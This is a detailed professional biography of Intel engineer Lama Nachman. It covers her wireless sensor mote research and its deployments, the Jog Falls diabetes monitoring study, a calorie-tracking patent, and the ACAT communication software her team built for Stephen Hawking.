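# Lama Nachman: a professional biography

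## Education, first jobs and the first Intel Mote, to 2005

Lama Nachman is a computer engineer who joined the chip maker Intel in 2003 and rose to one of its highest technical ranks. Outside the company, people know her mainly for leading the team that built technology to help the physicist Stephen Hawking communicate, as Lee reported in *Bay Area Researcher Recalls Work To Enable Stephen Hawking To Communicate*. She spent her first years at Intel working on small battery-powered sensors that pass their readings to one another by radio.

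Nachman has spent most of her career at Intel Labs, the company's research organisation, which is separate from the units that make and sell its products. Research teams there develop ideas and then try to hand them over to a product unit. MIT Technology Review's *Lama Nachman*, a speaker biography from 2021, describes her team's job this way. In 2025 the Labs came under the chief technology and AI officer, according to Intel's *Sachin Katti*.

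Intel also has its own ladder of ranks for engineers and scientists. A July 2026 CTech profile of another Intel engineer equated the rank of Fellow with vice president. Senior Fellow, Nachman's rank according to HR Policy Association's *Lama Nachman*, is one step higher. Senior principal engineer, her earlier rank according to The Org's *Lama Nachman*, is below both.

### Education and first jobs

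Nachman studied at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The best evidence for the dates is the university's own. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *ECE External Advisory Board*, a list of the people who advise its electrical and computer engineering department, credits her with a bachelor's degree in computer engineering in 1992 and a master's in electrical and computer engineering in 1995. Speaker biographies usually give both degrees as computer engineering. The difference is small, and the university's wording is the one to follow. (The same list, for 2026, has her affiliation as "Independent" and not as Intel.)

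Nachman's career between 1995 and 2003 is less clearly documented. According to MIT Technology Review, she held "senior positions" at Microsoft and two smaller firms, Weave Innovations and Ubicom, before she joined Intel. The Org, a website of company organisation charts, describes her jobs at the three firms as software engineering, spells Ubicom as "Ubicomp", and adds an earlier period at Intel as a computer architect. Neither profile gives dates, and they list the three firms in different orders.

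Nachman said in an Intel podcast, recorded about 2021, that she joined the company in 2003. She mentioned no earlier job there, but she was briefly summarizing her research, not listing every job. The accounts are consistent if she worked at Intel soon after university, left, and came back. Her 2021 biography credits her with 23 years of experience, which would start in about 1998 and leave three years after her master's degree unaccounted for. She could have had a first job at Intel in those years, but the gap doesn't prove it. She worked at Microsoft, Weave Innovations and Ubicom before 2003. The Org is the only source for the computer architect job.

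### Sensor networks and motes

Nachman said in the podcast that her work at Intel began with wireless sensor networks. These networks are made up of many small devices called motes, each with a processor, a radio, sensors and a power supply. Each mote measures something, such as temperature or vibration, and sends the reading by radio to a neighbouring mote, which passes it on until it reaches a computer. Vision Systems Design explained in 2004 that the word "mote" comes from Smart Dust, a project with US military funding to shrink the devices to the size of particles.

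Unlike a phone or a laptop, a mote is not recharged. *The Platforms Enabling Wireless Sensor Networks*, a June 2004 overview by Hill, Horton and colleagues, describes motes that have to run for years in the field without anyone touching them. A typical general-purpose mote does this by sleeping all but 1–2% of the time. Its operating system, usually TinyOS from the University of California, Berkeley, turns off the radio, the processor and the sensors separately whenever each is idle.

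Hill and colleagues sort the hardware into four classes and use a building's security system to show how they work together. Thousands of tiny tags on laptops and other valuables only report that they are still there. Hundreds of general-purpose motes monitor doors and windows. A few dozen high-bandwidth nodes handle cameras and microphones, and a handful of gateways connect the system to an ordinary computer network. The standard general-purpose mote at the time was the Mica2, which Berkeley designed and Crossbow Technology sold. Intel's first mote belonged with the high-bandwidth nodes.

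### The first Intel Mote

According to Hill and colleagues, Intel first produced the Intel Mote in May 2003. Nachman joined Intel that year, so the basic hardware already existed or was nearly finished when she started, and it would be wrong to call it her invention. Ralph Kling led the project. Vision Systems Design interviewed him after Intel showed the mote at its developer forum in September 2004. Nachman's contribution is clearest from the publications. She is the first author of *The Intel Mote platform* (Nachman, Kling and colleagues, 2005), the conference paper that describes how the motes form a network over Bluetooth.

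Kling, Adler and colleagues (2005), in *Intel Mote‐based sensor networks*, list the design goals as a faster processor, a quicker and more reliable radio, and off-the-shelf parts to keep the price down. The team met the last goal by using a Zeevo chip that combined an ARM processor core with a Bluetooth radio. They then ported TinyOS to the ARM core. *A Modular Architecture for Nodes in Wireless Sensor Networks* highlights the connectors, which let users stack more boards on top, such as sensor or power boards. Kling's eventual aim was to fit everything, including the battery, into one device.

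Intel wanted more computing power than the Mica2 had for applications such as vibration sensing, which the team cared about most. The sensor board took 19,200 16-bit readings a second, or about 307 kilobits a second. The Mica2's radio could send at most 38.4 kilobits a second, so the mote had to store a recording before sending it. But one recording took up 6 kB, and the Mica2 had 4 kB of working memory.

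### Two kinds of mote in a chip plant

The fullest test of the two designs appeared in *Design and Deployment of Industrial Sensor Networks*, a November 2005 paper by Krishnamurthy, Adler and six colleagues for SenSys, the main conference on sensor networks. Seven of the eight were at Intel. The names after the lead author's are in alphabetical order, so Nachman's seventh place doesn't indicate her share of the work. For details of the Bluetooth network, however, the paper relies on an earlier one that she led.

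The application was predictive maintenance. A worn bearing or an unbalanced shaft makes a machine vibrate at particular frequencies. An accelerometer bolted to the machine picks up the vibration, and software splits the signal into its frequencies so that engineers can spot a growing peak before the part fails. In 2005 a plant could either send a technician round with a hand-held instrument or wire every sensor to a central system. Wiring paid for itself only where a failure might cost more than $250,000. Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimated that fewer than 10% of the market had wired systems and about 20% relied on manual rounds, and they aimed to serve the rest.

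They installed three clusters of Mica2 motes and three of Intel Motes in the building that supplies a semiconductor plant with pure water and gases. The plant was probably Intel's Ronler Acres site in Hillsboro, Oregon, where co-author Mick Flanigan, a vibration engineer, showed a similar system to Plant Services for its article *Wireless vibration sensors save tens of thousand in equipment operation and maintenance*. All the motes in a cluster woke together. Each in turn recorded its sensor readings and sent them to a gateway, a small Linux computer called a Stargate, which forwarded them over Wi-Fi towards a server running ordinary maintenance software. The gateway's own mote then sent the others a sleep duration.

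| | Mica2 | Intel Mote |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 8-bit, 8 MHz | 32-bit, 12 MHz |
| Working memory | 4 kB | 64 kB |
| Radio, maximum rate | 38.4 kb/s | 750 kb/s |
| Time awake per collection | about 2 hours | about 11 minutes |
| Battery charge per collection | about 44 mAh | about 4.6 mAh |
| Current while asleep | 0.05 mA | 0.7 mA, or 3 mA with radio links kept open |

The rows on time and charge are sums from the currents and durations that Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured. The Intel Mote drew about as much current as the Mica2 while working but finished in about a tenth of the time. Its sensor board was also simpler. The Mica2's board needed extra memory and a second processor to manage it, which used about 45 milliwatts when active, while the control chip on the Intel Mote's board used about half a milliwatt.

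Only part of that tenfold gap comes from the hardware. The team had set the Mica2's transfer protocol very conservatively and admitted that this reduced its performance. One of the Mica2 clusters also stood near power-line equipment that jammed its radio. The Intel Mote seems to have been better designed for such interference, since Intel Motes tested in the same spot lost no data, probably because Bluetooth uses a different frequency band and hops between frequencies.

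The Intel Mote's weakness was its power use during sleep. Bluetooth devices communicate over fixed connections, and maintaining those so that the network could respond within about a minute drew 3 milliamps continuously. Even with the connections dropped, the Intel Mote used fourteen times the sleeping current of the older Mica2. On the figures in the table, the Mica2 becomes more economical once the motes sleep for longer than about 60 hours at a time, so the Intel Mote would last longer with daily readings but not with weekly ones.

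### The tanker

The second site was an oil tanker in the North Sea. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not name it, but Fierce Electronics' *Shipboard machine monitoring for predictive maintenance* identifies it as BP's *Loch Rannoch*, about 1,000 feet long, which carried crude to a terminal in Shetland. BP wanted a site as harsh as a refinery but without the refinery rule that every device be certified as unable to cause an explosion. The ship's engine room met these requirements. It was hot and full of vibrating steel, and watertight doors divided it into compartments.

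The team fitted 150 accelerometers to pumps and other machinery and wired them to 26 motes. The often repeated figure of 160 motes, which Plant Services took from *The Economist*, probably counts the sensors. The 16 motes in the starboard compartment slept for 18 hours between collections, to test how long their batteries could last. The 10 in the centre compartment slept for only five hours, so that their batteries would run down early. When a closed door cut off a compartment, its gateway stored the data until someone opened the door.

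Both groups of motes lasted longer than forecast. The starboard motes ran for 19 weeks from August 2004, though the team had expected good data for only 82 days. The centre motes lasted six weeks against a forecast of three. Most motes delivered at least 80% of their expected recordings. They took readings roughly every 20 hours, far more often than before. Technicians with hand-held instruments had checked the machines every six to eight weeks, a BP manager told Fierce Electronics.

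The four-month run on the ship probably did not use the Intel Mote. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not name the model, but each collection took two hours or more, which matches the Mica2 rather than the Intel Mote's 11 minutes. Fierce Electronics also reports that the ship's motes had 8-bit processors at first. The run is good evidence for the team's software and network design, but provides little evidence about Intel's own hardware.

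Much of that software consisted of ways to recover from trouble. Motes that received nothing for too long restarted themselves. The team kept all the important information about the network's state at the gateway end, so a mote could lose its memory without much harm, and they restarted every mote after each collection. They also reset the gateways regularly, which they called "brute force". They did not enable the motes' restarts until testing was over, because restarting hides bugs.

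The system needed all this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues list 17 failures in the starboard compartment over the first 11 weeks. Typically a whole cluster stopped communicating halfway through a collection and worked normally again at the next one. They suspected radio interference in nine cases, although their earlier survey of the engine room had found none. A faulty serial port, a power cut across the ship and one mote that flooded the network with messages caused other failures.

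The two accounts of the trial differ on how the steel affected radio signals. In Fierce Electronics, engineers from BP and Crossbow describe reflections off the metal as a serious problem, which they solved by having motes relay one another's data around obstacles. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the reflections helped. In their survey, more than 99% of the Mica2s' test packets arrived in a single hop from anywhere within a compartment. Relaying was uncommon at both sites, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues valued it mostly as a safeguard against changing radio conditions. Their account is preferable because it is based on measurements.

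### The cost table

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also worked out what each method would cost in a typical factory, partly from earlier installations and partly from estimates.

| | Manual rounds | Wired system | Wireless network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, installed | $1,260,000 | $1,260,000 | $1,260,000 |
| Other hardware | $144,000 | $2,268,000 | $298,000 |
| Installing that hardware | $0 | $3,375,000 | $1,989,474 |
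| Labour to collect data | $168,000 | $3,360 | $3,360 |
| Total | $1,572,000 | $6,906,360 | $3,550,834 |
| Total without sensors | $312,000 | $5,646,360 | $2,290,834 |

The wireless network costs about 41% as much as the wired one without sensors, which cost the same in every case, and 51% as much with them. Cheap motes account for only part of the saving, because installation makes up 87% of the wireless network's cost without sensors. The column's figures are also for motes that send data by radio but draw power from a cable, whereas the motes in both trials ran on batteries. Batteries would remove some of the wiring but would need replacing, and the table includes neither effect.

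Manual rounds are by far the cheapest option, at about a seventh of the wireless figure, so the case for wireless depends on what more frequent readings are worth. Flanigan told Plant Services that monthly rounds at Hillsboro caught about 80% of failures and missed those that develop quickly. He also gave a much lower price for wireless, about $1,000 to equip a machine with six sensors, against $8,000 for a conventional system. The table is more believable, because his breakdown covers only parts and omits installation, the largest cost in the table.

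### What the motes could not yet do

The recordings were too short to replace the hand-held instruments. The smallest gap between frequencies that software can resolve, in hertz, is about one divided by the length of the recording in seconds. Each measurement had 3,000 data points at 19,200 a second, so it lasted 0.16 seconds, and the gap could be no smaller than 6.4 Hz. Averaging to remove stray noise left Krishnamurthy and colleagues with a resolution of ±12 Hz, which they put at one twenty-fourth of what hand-held instruments offered. At that resolution, two faults with neighbouring frequencies would blur into a single peak.

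Matching the hand-held tools' frequency resolution of 0.5 Hz would take about two seconds of signal. At the paper's stated rate of 40,000 readings a second, that is 160 kB per sensor, two and a half times the Intel Mote's working memory. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not report that the network predicted a breakdown. They called the result a proof of concept and left maintenance decisions for the next phase, when they also planned to analyse the frequencies on the mote and send only the results.

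In BP's project too, the 8-bit processors could not handle that analysis, Fierce Electronics reports, so Intel and Crossbow replaced them with Intel's 32-bit XScale. Intel also built the Intel Mote 2 on the XScale processor family.

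## Intel Mote 2 and sensing for health, 2005 to 2011

Intel built the Intel Mote 2 (also written Imote2) to analyse long recordings on the mote itself, which the first Intel Mote had too little memory to do. Nachman then applied the same approach to people instead of machines, with sensors that estimate how many calories a person burns.

### The case for computing on the mote

Nachman, Huang and colleagues (2008) explained the reasoning for the design in *IMOTE2*, a paper presented at a conference in Crete. They wrote that most research on sensor networks had dealt with applications that take occasional readings and need only a simple processor to pass them on. They were interested in applications that gain from processing data "at the edge of the network", meaning on the mote that collects it. Three of Nachman's four co-authors, Jonathan Huang, Robert Adler and Ralph Kling, had also worked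 on the first mote.

In its 2006 data sheet, Intel names industrial vibration, structural monitoring, sound and images as the target applications, all of which produce data quickly. The board measures 36 by 48 mm. Its radio has a range of about 30 metres and follows IEEE 802.15.4, a standard for low-power, short-range links.

| | Intel Mote | Intel Mote 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | 12 MHz | 13 to 416 MHz |
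| Working memory | 64 kB | 256 kB, plus 32 MB of SDRAM |
| Radio, maximum rate | 750 kb/s (Bluetooth) | 250 kb/s (802.15.4) |
| Current while asleep | 0.7 mA, or 3 mA with radio links kept open | 0.387 mA |

The new processor could run up to 35 times as fast as the old one, but the new radio sent data only a third as fast as the old one.

The mote's sensor board takes readings and can wake the mote from sleep when it detects an event. The processor stores the readings in memory and reduces them to what the user needs, such as the strongest frequencies in a vibration, and the radio sends only the result. A coprocessor speeds up work on sound and images, and 32 MB of flash memory keeps data when the power is off.

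In vibration monitoring, the 160 kB recording needed to match a hand-held instrument fits easily in the new mote's memory. In a March 2008 paper, *On the performance of Bluetooth and IEEE 802.15.4 radios*, Shah, Nachman and Wan measured about 95 kb/s of useful data between two Intel Mote 2s a metre apart. At that rate, the recording takes about 13.5 seconds to send. By Intel's figures for current draw, sending it uses as much battery charge as 19 seconds of computing at 13 MHz with the radio off. Analysing the recording on the mote therefore saves charge if it takes less than about 19 seconds and the result is small. The saving is larger if other motes relay the data, because each would otherwise have to receive and resend the whole recording.

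Independent researchers Reinhardt and Burgstahler later examined the same trade-off in *Exploiting Platform Heterogeneity in Wireless Sensor Networks* (June 2013), comparing six kinds of mote to find out when a weak mote should hand a heavy task to a stronger neighbour. They first estimated that the Intel Mote 2 draws about 8 times the current of the Mulle, another mote, but runs about 10 times as fast, so it should use less energy for a given task. They took 66 mA as the processor's current, but Intel's figure includes the radio, so the estimate probably understates the Intel Mote 2's advantage.

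The same calculation favours the TelosB, a low-power mote that draws 1.8 mA at 4 MHz. The Intel Mote 2 needs about 37 times that current to run 26 times as fast. Clock speed is only a rough guide to performance, however, because the Intel Mote 2's 32-bit processor can do more in each cycle than the TelosB's 16-bit one. Reinhardt and Burgstahler also measured the energy each mote used for real tasks, including frequency analysis, compression and encryption. They concluded that handing heavy tasks to more powerful motes can save energy across a network, even after counting the energy used to send them the data.

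### Battery life

The Intel Mote 2 draws 0.387 mA in deep sleep and 44 mA at 13 MHz with the radio on. If it is active 1% of the time, its average current is:

0.99 × 0.387 mA + 0.01 × 44 mA ≈ 0.82 mA

A battery with an assumed capacity of 1,000 mAh would then last about 51 days, compared with about 23 hours if the mote were always active. Neither figure accounts for the energy the mote uses each time it starts up.

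Sleep accounts for almost half of that 0.82 mA, so even a mote that never woke would drain the battery in about 108 days. When asleep, the Intel Mote 2 draws roughly half the current of the first Intel Mote but nearly eight times that of the older Mica2. It is therefore much better suited to processing a lot of data than to reporting a temperature once an hour.

A long calculation uses less than a fifth as much charge at 104 MHz as at 13 MHz, and the mote can go back to sleep sooner. With the radio on, the mote draws 66 mA at 104 MHz, which is one and a half times the current it draws at 13 MHz, but it runs eight times as fast. The current rises so little because the processor doesn't need a higher voltage to reach 104 MHz.

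### Sale and use on a bridge

Intel licensed the design to Crossbow Technology, which already sold the Mica2. Crossbow's data sheet, *Imote2*, lists the mote with a battery board for three AAA cells and gives almost the same power figures as Intel. Fierce Electronics' *Wireless Sensor Network Platform from Crossbow* describes the Imote2 as the company's next-generation hardware for sensor network research and development.

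The best-documented use of the Intel Mote 2 outside Intel is on the second Jindo Bridge in South Korea, a cable-stayed bridge with a main span of 344 metres. *Structural health monitoring of a cable-stayed bridge using smart sensor technology* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2010) describes a network of 70 sensor nodes and two base stations. The University of Illinois, South Korea's KAIST and the University of Tokyo collaborated on the project. La Montagne and Bragorgos called the network the largest of its kind on any civil structure at the time in *Illinois researchers have developed an inexpensive, wireless bridge monitoring system*.

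The researchers chose this bridge partly because it already had a wired monitoring system. They built their own sensor board to measure vibration and fitted external antennas that extended the radio range to about 200 metres. Typhoons hit the area every year, so they also connected a wind sensor.

To save power, most nodes slept most of the time. A few "sentry" nodes woke at set times and briefly measured vibration or wind. If a reading passed a threshold, the sentry alerted the base station, which woke every node to record together. Jang and colleagues set several thresholds, each with its own limit on recordings, so that frequent small vibrations could not use up the quota before a storm arrived. Some nodes that were hard to reach had solar panels and 10,000 mAh rechargeable batteries.

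Each unit cost less than $500, including the solar equipment. Jang and colleagues compare this with an average of more than $15,000 per sensor channel for the wired system on the Bill Emerson Memorial Bridge in Missouri. The comparison overstates the difference, because the Missouri figure includes installation and the $500 does not.

Later work on the bridge supports Nachman's argument for processing data on the mote. *A wireless smart sensor network for automated monitoring of cable* describes how researchers used the motes to estimate the tension in the bridge's cables from the cables' vibrations. It reports that processing the data within the network significantly reduced radio traffic and power use. By then the mote was on sale under the name of another company, MEMSIC.

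### Putting the sensors on people

By 2008 Nachman was also studying sensors that people wear. Unlike a mote on a pump or a bridge, which stays in one place and can have a large battery, a wearable sensor moves with its wearer and has to be small enough to be comfortable, which limits its battery. The body also blocks radio signals. Shah and colleagues cite earlier research that compared the body to aluminium in this respect.

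Shah and colleagues measured the effect with both generations of Intel's mote, the first for Bluetooth and the second for 802.15.4. They credit the Intel Mote 2 to a 2005 conference demonstration with Adler as first author. Five volunteers took part, though most tests used three of them for each radio. They sat, stood or walked while wearing a receiver on the right side of the waist and a transmitter on the ear, chest, waist, knee or ankle.

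The Intel Mote 2's radio was less reliable when the mote was worn on the body. With the motes on a table, 99.78% of its 100-byte packets arrived. On the body the average fell to 86.95%, and walking gave the worst results. Most interruptions lasted less than 20 milliseconds, but the longest lasted more than 10 seconds, so a sensor would have to store its readings for that long to avoid losing them.

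Bluetooth lost no packets because it automatically resends missing ones. When the team turned on resending for 802.15.4 in a test with one seated person, every packet arrived, but the data rate from ankle to waist dropped from 78 to 46 kb/s.

Shah and colleagues judged Bluetooth better overall for networks on the body, although Intel had dropped it from the Intel Mote 2. The comparison was not quite fair, since the 802.15.4 motes ran a protocol similar but not identical to the standard. The team also did not measure power use, but estimated from component data sheets that 802.15.4 consumed a half to a third as much power as Bluetooth. But many phones already had Bluetooth, and Nachman's next health project relied on a phone.

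### Jog Falls

Jog Falls was a system for people with diabetes and their doctors. *Jog falls* (Nachman, Baxi and colleagues, 2010) describes its three parts: wearable sensors that estimate how much energy a person uses, a program in which patients log what they eat, and a website for the physician. Patients could see their activity goals and the nutritional value of their meals.

Fifteen people used Jog Falls for 63 days at Manipal University in India. Nachman and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between weight loss and hours of use. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the system caused the weight loss, because the study had no control group and the people most determined to lose weight may also have used the system most.

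*Ambulatory Energy Expenditure Estimation* (Shahabdeen, Baxi and Nachman, 2010) describes the two sensors. The chest sensor measured heart rate and upper-body movement. The hip sensor detected whether the person was sitting, walking or running, and how fast. Neither was an Intel Mote 2, but both applied the reasoning behind its design by processing their signals on the device and sending a few numbers to a phone every five seconds. The chest sensor, for example, sent a heart rate instead of the full electrical trace of the heartbeat.

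The phone then estimated effort in metabolic equivalents, or METs. Multiplying METs by a person's weight in kilograms gives the kilocalories burned per hour, so someone weighing 70 kg and exercising at 3 METs burns 210 kilocalories an hour. Heart rate at the same effort varies with fitness, so each participant first walked at several speeds to calibrate the system.

Neither heart rate nor movement is a reliable measure of effort by itself. Shahabdeen and colleagues had the phone choose between them every minute:

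| Situation | Estimate from heart rate | Estimate from movement | What the phone uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong emotion while sitting still | Too high | Better | Movement |
| Recovering from exercise | Too high | Too low | Heart rate at first, then movement |
| Riding in a vehicle | Better | Too high, because of vibration | Heart rate |
| Carrying a heavy load | Better | Too low | Heart rate |

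The phone chose which sensor to use with a Bayesian network, a model of how likely different things are to occur together. The inputs were how far the heart rate was above its resting level, whether it was rising or falling, and how much the upper and lower body were moving. From these, the network calculated the probability that each sensor was giving a valid reading, and the phone normally used the sensor with the highest probability. If a sensor's data was missing, the network averaged over the values the data might have had.

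The team tested this in a laboratory against a calorimeter, which measures the oxygen a person takes up. Four people walked, ran, cycled and lifted weights. Estimates of the energy they used were 22% too high from heart rate alone, 10% too low from movement alone, and 5% too high when the method switched between the two. The team trained the model on data from the same experiment, so the error would probably be larger for new people. Shahabdeen and colleagues acknowledged that they had too little training data to claim that the method works generally.

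The calorimeter affected the results. It needs a large mouthpiece and a plugged nose, and all four people had raised heart rates before they started exercising, possibly from anxiety. The team had to measure their resting heart rates again without the calorimeter. Strong emotions and car journeys were also hard to reproduce in the laboratory, so the team adjusted the model for those cases by hand.

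In a separate test, the system came within 5% of a commercial armband, the BodyBugg, over a full day. The team had used the armband to calibrate the chest sensor, so the two were not fully independent. They differed on a car journey, when the armband recorded a seated passenger as working as hard as a runner.

During daily life in the Manipal study, the system ran for an average of 13 hours a day, but battery or radio problems left only one sensor working about 30% of the time. On one day that the team analysed, heart rate alone and movement alone each gave energy expenditure totals 15–20% below the combined method. Nobody wore a calorimeter outside the laboratory, so it isn't clear which total was most accurate.

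Monitoring patients also raises privacy concerns that monitoring a pump does not. Jog Falls gave doctors what Nachman and colleagues call a "comprehensive and unbiased view" of a patient's activity and eating. That can improve a doctor's advice, but it also exposes habits a patient might prefer to keep private.

### The calorie patent

Nachman returned to the problem of missing sensors in a patent application that Intel filed on March 30, 2016. The United States granted the patent on October 24, 2023, according to the patent website TREA. The published application, *Tracking Caloric Expenditure Using Sensor Driven Fingerprints* (Nachman, Lu and colleagues, 2017), lists seven inventors, including Huang, from the mote papers, and Rahul Shah, from the radio study.

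The invention estimates calories burned when someone has left their fitness band at home. When the person has both band and phone, the system links the band's calorie figures to patterns in the phone's sensor data, called "fingerprints". At a gym, a fingerprint might combine the phone's location with the vibration of a treadmill it is resting on. On a day without the band, the system uses the calorie figure linked to the closest stored fingerprint instead of assuming that the person is sitting still.

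This approach needs much more information about the person's surroundings than Jog Falls did. Possible inputs include location, Wi-Fi signals, sound and camera images. By 2016, using such data to work out what a person was doing had become a central part of Nachman's research.

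## Anticipatory computing and assistive communication, from 2011

Nachman's health sensors inferred what a person was doing and left the next step to the patient or doctor. She also directed Intel's Anticipatory Computing Lab, which aimed to build software that predicts what a person will need and acts on the prediction. The OECD's biography of her describes research that uses sensing to understand people, anticipate their needs and act on their behalf.

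In January 2013, Justin Rattner, then Intel's chief technology officer and director of Intel Labs, gave examples of such work across the company in Scientific American's *Chipmaker Races to Save Stephen Hawking’s Speech as His Condition Deteriorates*. One was the Magic Carpet, a rug with built-in sensors that Intel developed with GE. It recorded a person's usual routine and gait, and sounded an alert when they changed. Another was a device that would remind its owner to carry enough cash for an errand. Predicting that need takes much more guesswork, and Rattner wanted to combine sensor readings with the owner's calendar, social networks and browsing habits.

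It isn't clear when the lab began or whether Nachman founded it. Intel (2020) calls her its director but gives no founding date. The same profile lists nine developers of the lab's best-known software, including Nachman, but the lab may have been larger. Nachman was a principal engineer in December 2014, according to Scientific American's *Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World*, and Intel still used that title in June 2017. She was an Intel Fellow by March 2018, according to an Intel statement in TelecomTV's *Stephen Hawking* (2018).

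### How the Hawking project began

Stephen Hawking had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. He lost his voice after a tracheotomy in 1985 and from then on spoke through a computer. Intel became involved in 1997. That March, Hawking demonstrated a notebook computer that Intel engineers had modified for him, according to Intel's *Professor Stephen Hawking Stays Connected To The World* (1997). Another Intel engineer, Travis Bonifield, later built his custom PCs and delivered them to England by hand. Nachman's team worked mainly on the software.

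While Hawking could still use his hand, he managed about 15 words a minute. By January 2012 he was down to about one, according to *Intel Explores Ways to Help Hawking Speak* (2012), an Associated Press story in R&D World. In late 2011 he had asked Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore whether the company could help.

Accounts differ on when Nachman began working with Hawking. Lee reported for CBS that they first met in 2011. On December 2, 2014, Intel referred to three years of work with him in a press release and two years in an article, which would put the start in late 2011 or in 2012. The dates are compatible if the first visit was at the end of 2011 and design work began the next year. In January 2012 Rattner said that the team in England was there to gather data for further study. Intel's 2020 profile credits Nachman with "almost eight years" of helping Hawking, which is too long, because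 he died on March 14, 2018, little more than six years after he contacted Moore.

### From a cheek movement to speech

Hawking's system turned one small movement into speech:

1. Hawking twitched his cheek, and an infrared sensor on his glasses detected the change in light.
2. The computer treated the twitch as the press of a button.
3. A cursor moved continuously across the choices on the screen, and the press selected the one it had reached.
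4. As he spelled a word, the software suggested ways to finish it and likely next words, which he could select in the same way.
5. The computer sent the finished text to a hardware synthesizer on the back of his wheelchair, which spoke it in his familiar voice.

This is slow because a single switch only lets the user choose when to press. If a screen has 30 choices and the cursor visits them one by one, it takes about 15 steps on average to reach the right one. A user who misses it has to wait for the cursor to return to it.

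A system can speed this up by getting more signals from the user or by requiring fewer selections. Rattner preferred the first approach. In 2012 he backed using cameras to read tiny movements of Hawking's face, and a year later he pointed out that even two signals would be enough for Morse code. But the system Intel presented in December 2014 still used the cheek switch, and its improvements came from requiring fewer selections.

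### What Hawking refused and what the team changed

Nachman told Scientific American that Hawking did not want a new system. The team therefore had to work with the equipment he already used, which ruled out electroencephalography (EEG), a method of recording the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and new approaches to eye tracking.

He also kept his voice, although newer synthesizers sounded more human. In 2006 he said that he identified with it and had not heard one he liked better, according to The Next Web's *How Intel helped give the ‘world’s first’ cyborg a voice* (2020). The voice came from a 1988 circuit board that was no longer in production. An engineer named Deisher and his colleagues, an Intel team separate from Nachman's group, reproduced it in software in case the hardware failed, according to Arizona State University's *Giving voice to genius*.

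Nachman spent a week in Cambridge several times a year to watch how Hawking wrote, gave lectures and searched the web. Much of the delay came from steps other than typing. To search the web, he had to leave his communication window, move the mouse to the browser, move it to the search bar and then type. The new software automated every step except the typing. The team also added contextual menus, which change with the program in use. In Microsoft Word, for example, he could open or save a document with a single selection.

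Opening a file took Hawking several minutes and was one of his worst problems. Nachman told Lee that she thought of a solution in the middle of the night while on holiday in Italy. She phoned the project's software engineer, who built it in a day, and it worked when she tried it with Hawking on her way home.

The London company SwiftKey supplied the new word prediction. According to IBTimes UK's *Professor Stephen Hawking Launches New Speech System with Intel*, the company built a language model from Hawking's writing, so the suggestions reflected his vocabulary. The software kept learning as he typed.

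### How much faster he became

Intel (2014) reported that Hawking typed twice as fast with the new system and did common tasks ten times as fast. In the press release, Intel did not give the starting speeds or explain how it measured the gains. If he started at one word a minute, he reached about two. Rattner had hoped for five or even ten words a minute.

Intel also said that Hawking now had to type less than 20% of all characters. Choosing a suggested word still took time, because the cursor had to reach it, so this figure doesn't imply a fivefold gain in speed. The old system probably had some word prediction too, since Rattner described the new predictor as "better". Without the old system's percentage, the 20% figure doesn't show how much the new system improved on it.

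Computer use probably improved more than speech. Nachman told Scientific American that tasks that had taken up to 15 steps now took five or fewer. Tech in Japan's *How Intel and ThinkPad gave voice to famous scientist Stephen Hawking* reports that the time to open a file fell from four minutes to under ten seconds. The article is a weak source, an anonymous translation from about 2017, but its four-minute figure agrees with the "several minutes" in Lee's account.

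The team kept working on the cheek sensor because Hawking's muscles behaved differently from day to day. Nachman was due in Cambridge to test a new sensor with him in the month he died.

### ACAT as public software

Intel named the software the Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit, or ACAT. In December 2014 the company promised it to researchers and developers by January 2015. Intel released it publicly on August 18, 2015, according to The Wire's *Intel frees software that lets Hawking speak*. Physics Today's *Intel releases software behind Stephen Hawking’s talking computer* (2015) confirms that the release included the full source code.

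ACAT is now free to use on Windows 10 and 11, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets developers change it and share their versions. It uses a standard Windows voice rather than Hawking's, which Nachman described in 2017 as "IP protected".

ACAT accepts input from keyboards, switches, cameras and, in recent versions, EEG headsets. The camera option uses an ordinary webcam instead of the infrared sensor, and the software treats a cheek twitch or a raised eyebrow as a button press. The user has to sit 30 to 60 cm from the camera and keep their head perfectly still, according to Intel's *Releases*, so this option would not suit people with involuntary head movements.

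Intel's *Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit (ACAT)*, an overview of the software, compares the main versions:

| Feature | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with a scanning cursor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contextual menus for other programs | Yes | No | No |
| Mouse control | Yes | No | No |
| Several languages | Yes | No | No |
| Choice of typing modes | No | Yes | Yes |
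| Brain-signal input | No | No | Yes |

Newer versions are better for conversation but worse for controlling a computer. Only version 1.5 has the contextual menus that helped Hawking so much, but Intel now tells users to download version 2.0.

Version 3.0 added brain signals for people who cannot reliably move any muscle. It uses an EEG kit from OpenBCI that Intel describes as relatively low-cost. (A description of an Intel demonstration, Intel's *Assistive Computing*, credits version 2.0 with this feature, but the release notes and the table both place it in 3.0.)

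The latest version is a developer preview of 4.0, whose notes in Intel's *Releases* are dated December 31, 2025. It supports only one headset, the Unicorn Hybrid Black, a ready-made wireless model with eight channels. The preview also has a compact window that leaves room for other programs, and some support for Spanish. The notes for 3.0 and 4.0 don't give a speed or an error rate for typing with brain signals, so it's hard to judge how useful this input is in practice. The last full release, 3.13, contains only a security fix.

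There is little evidence of how many people use ACAT. Physics Today reported in 2015 that other people with motor neurone disease had already used it. Tech in Japan reports 10,000 downloads in the first week, but no stronger source confirms this. By August 2026 about 3,200 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but a star is a kind of bookmark and often comes from a developer. The figure of three million in Intel's 2014 press release estimates how many people have motor neurone disease or quadriplegia, not how many use the software.

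### Peter Scott-Morgan and gaze control

The British roboticist Peter Scott-Morgan learned in 2017 that he had motor neurone disease. He planned to replace each ability he lost with a machine and called himself a cyborg. Nachman heard him speak at a London conference in early 2019, according to The Next Web. Nawrat reports in *Defeating motor neuron disease* that Scott-Morgan contacted Intel, and both accounts may be true.

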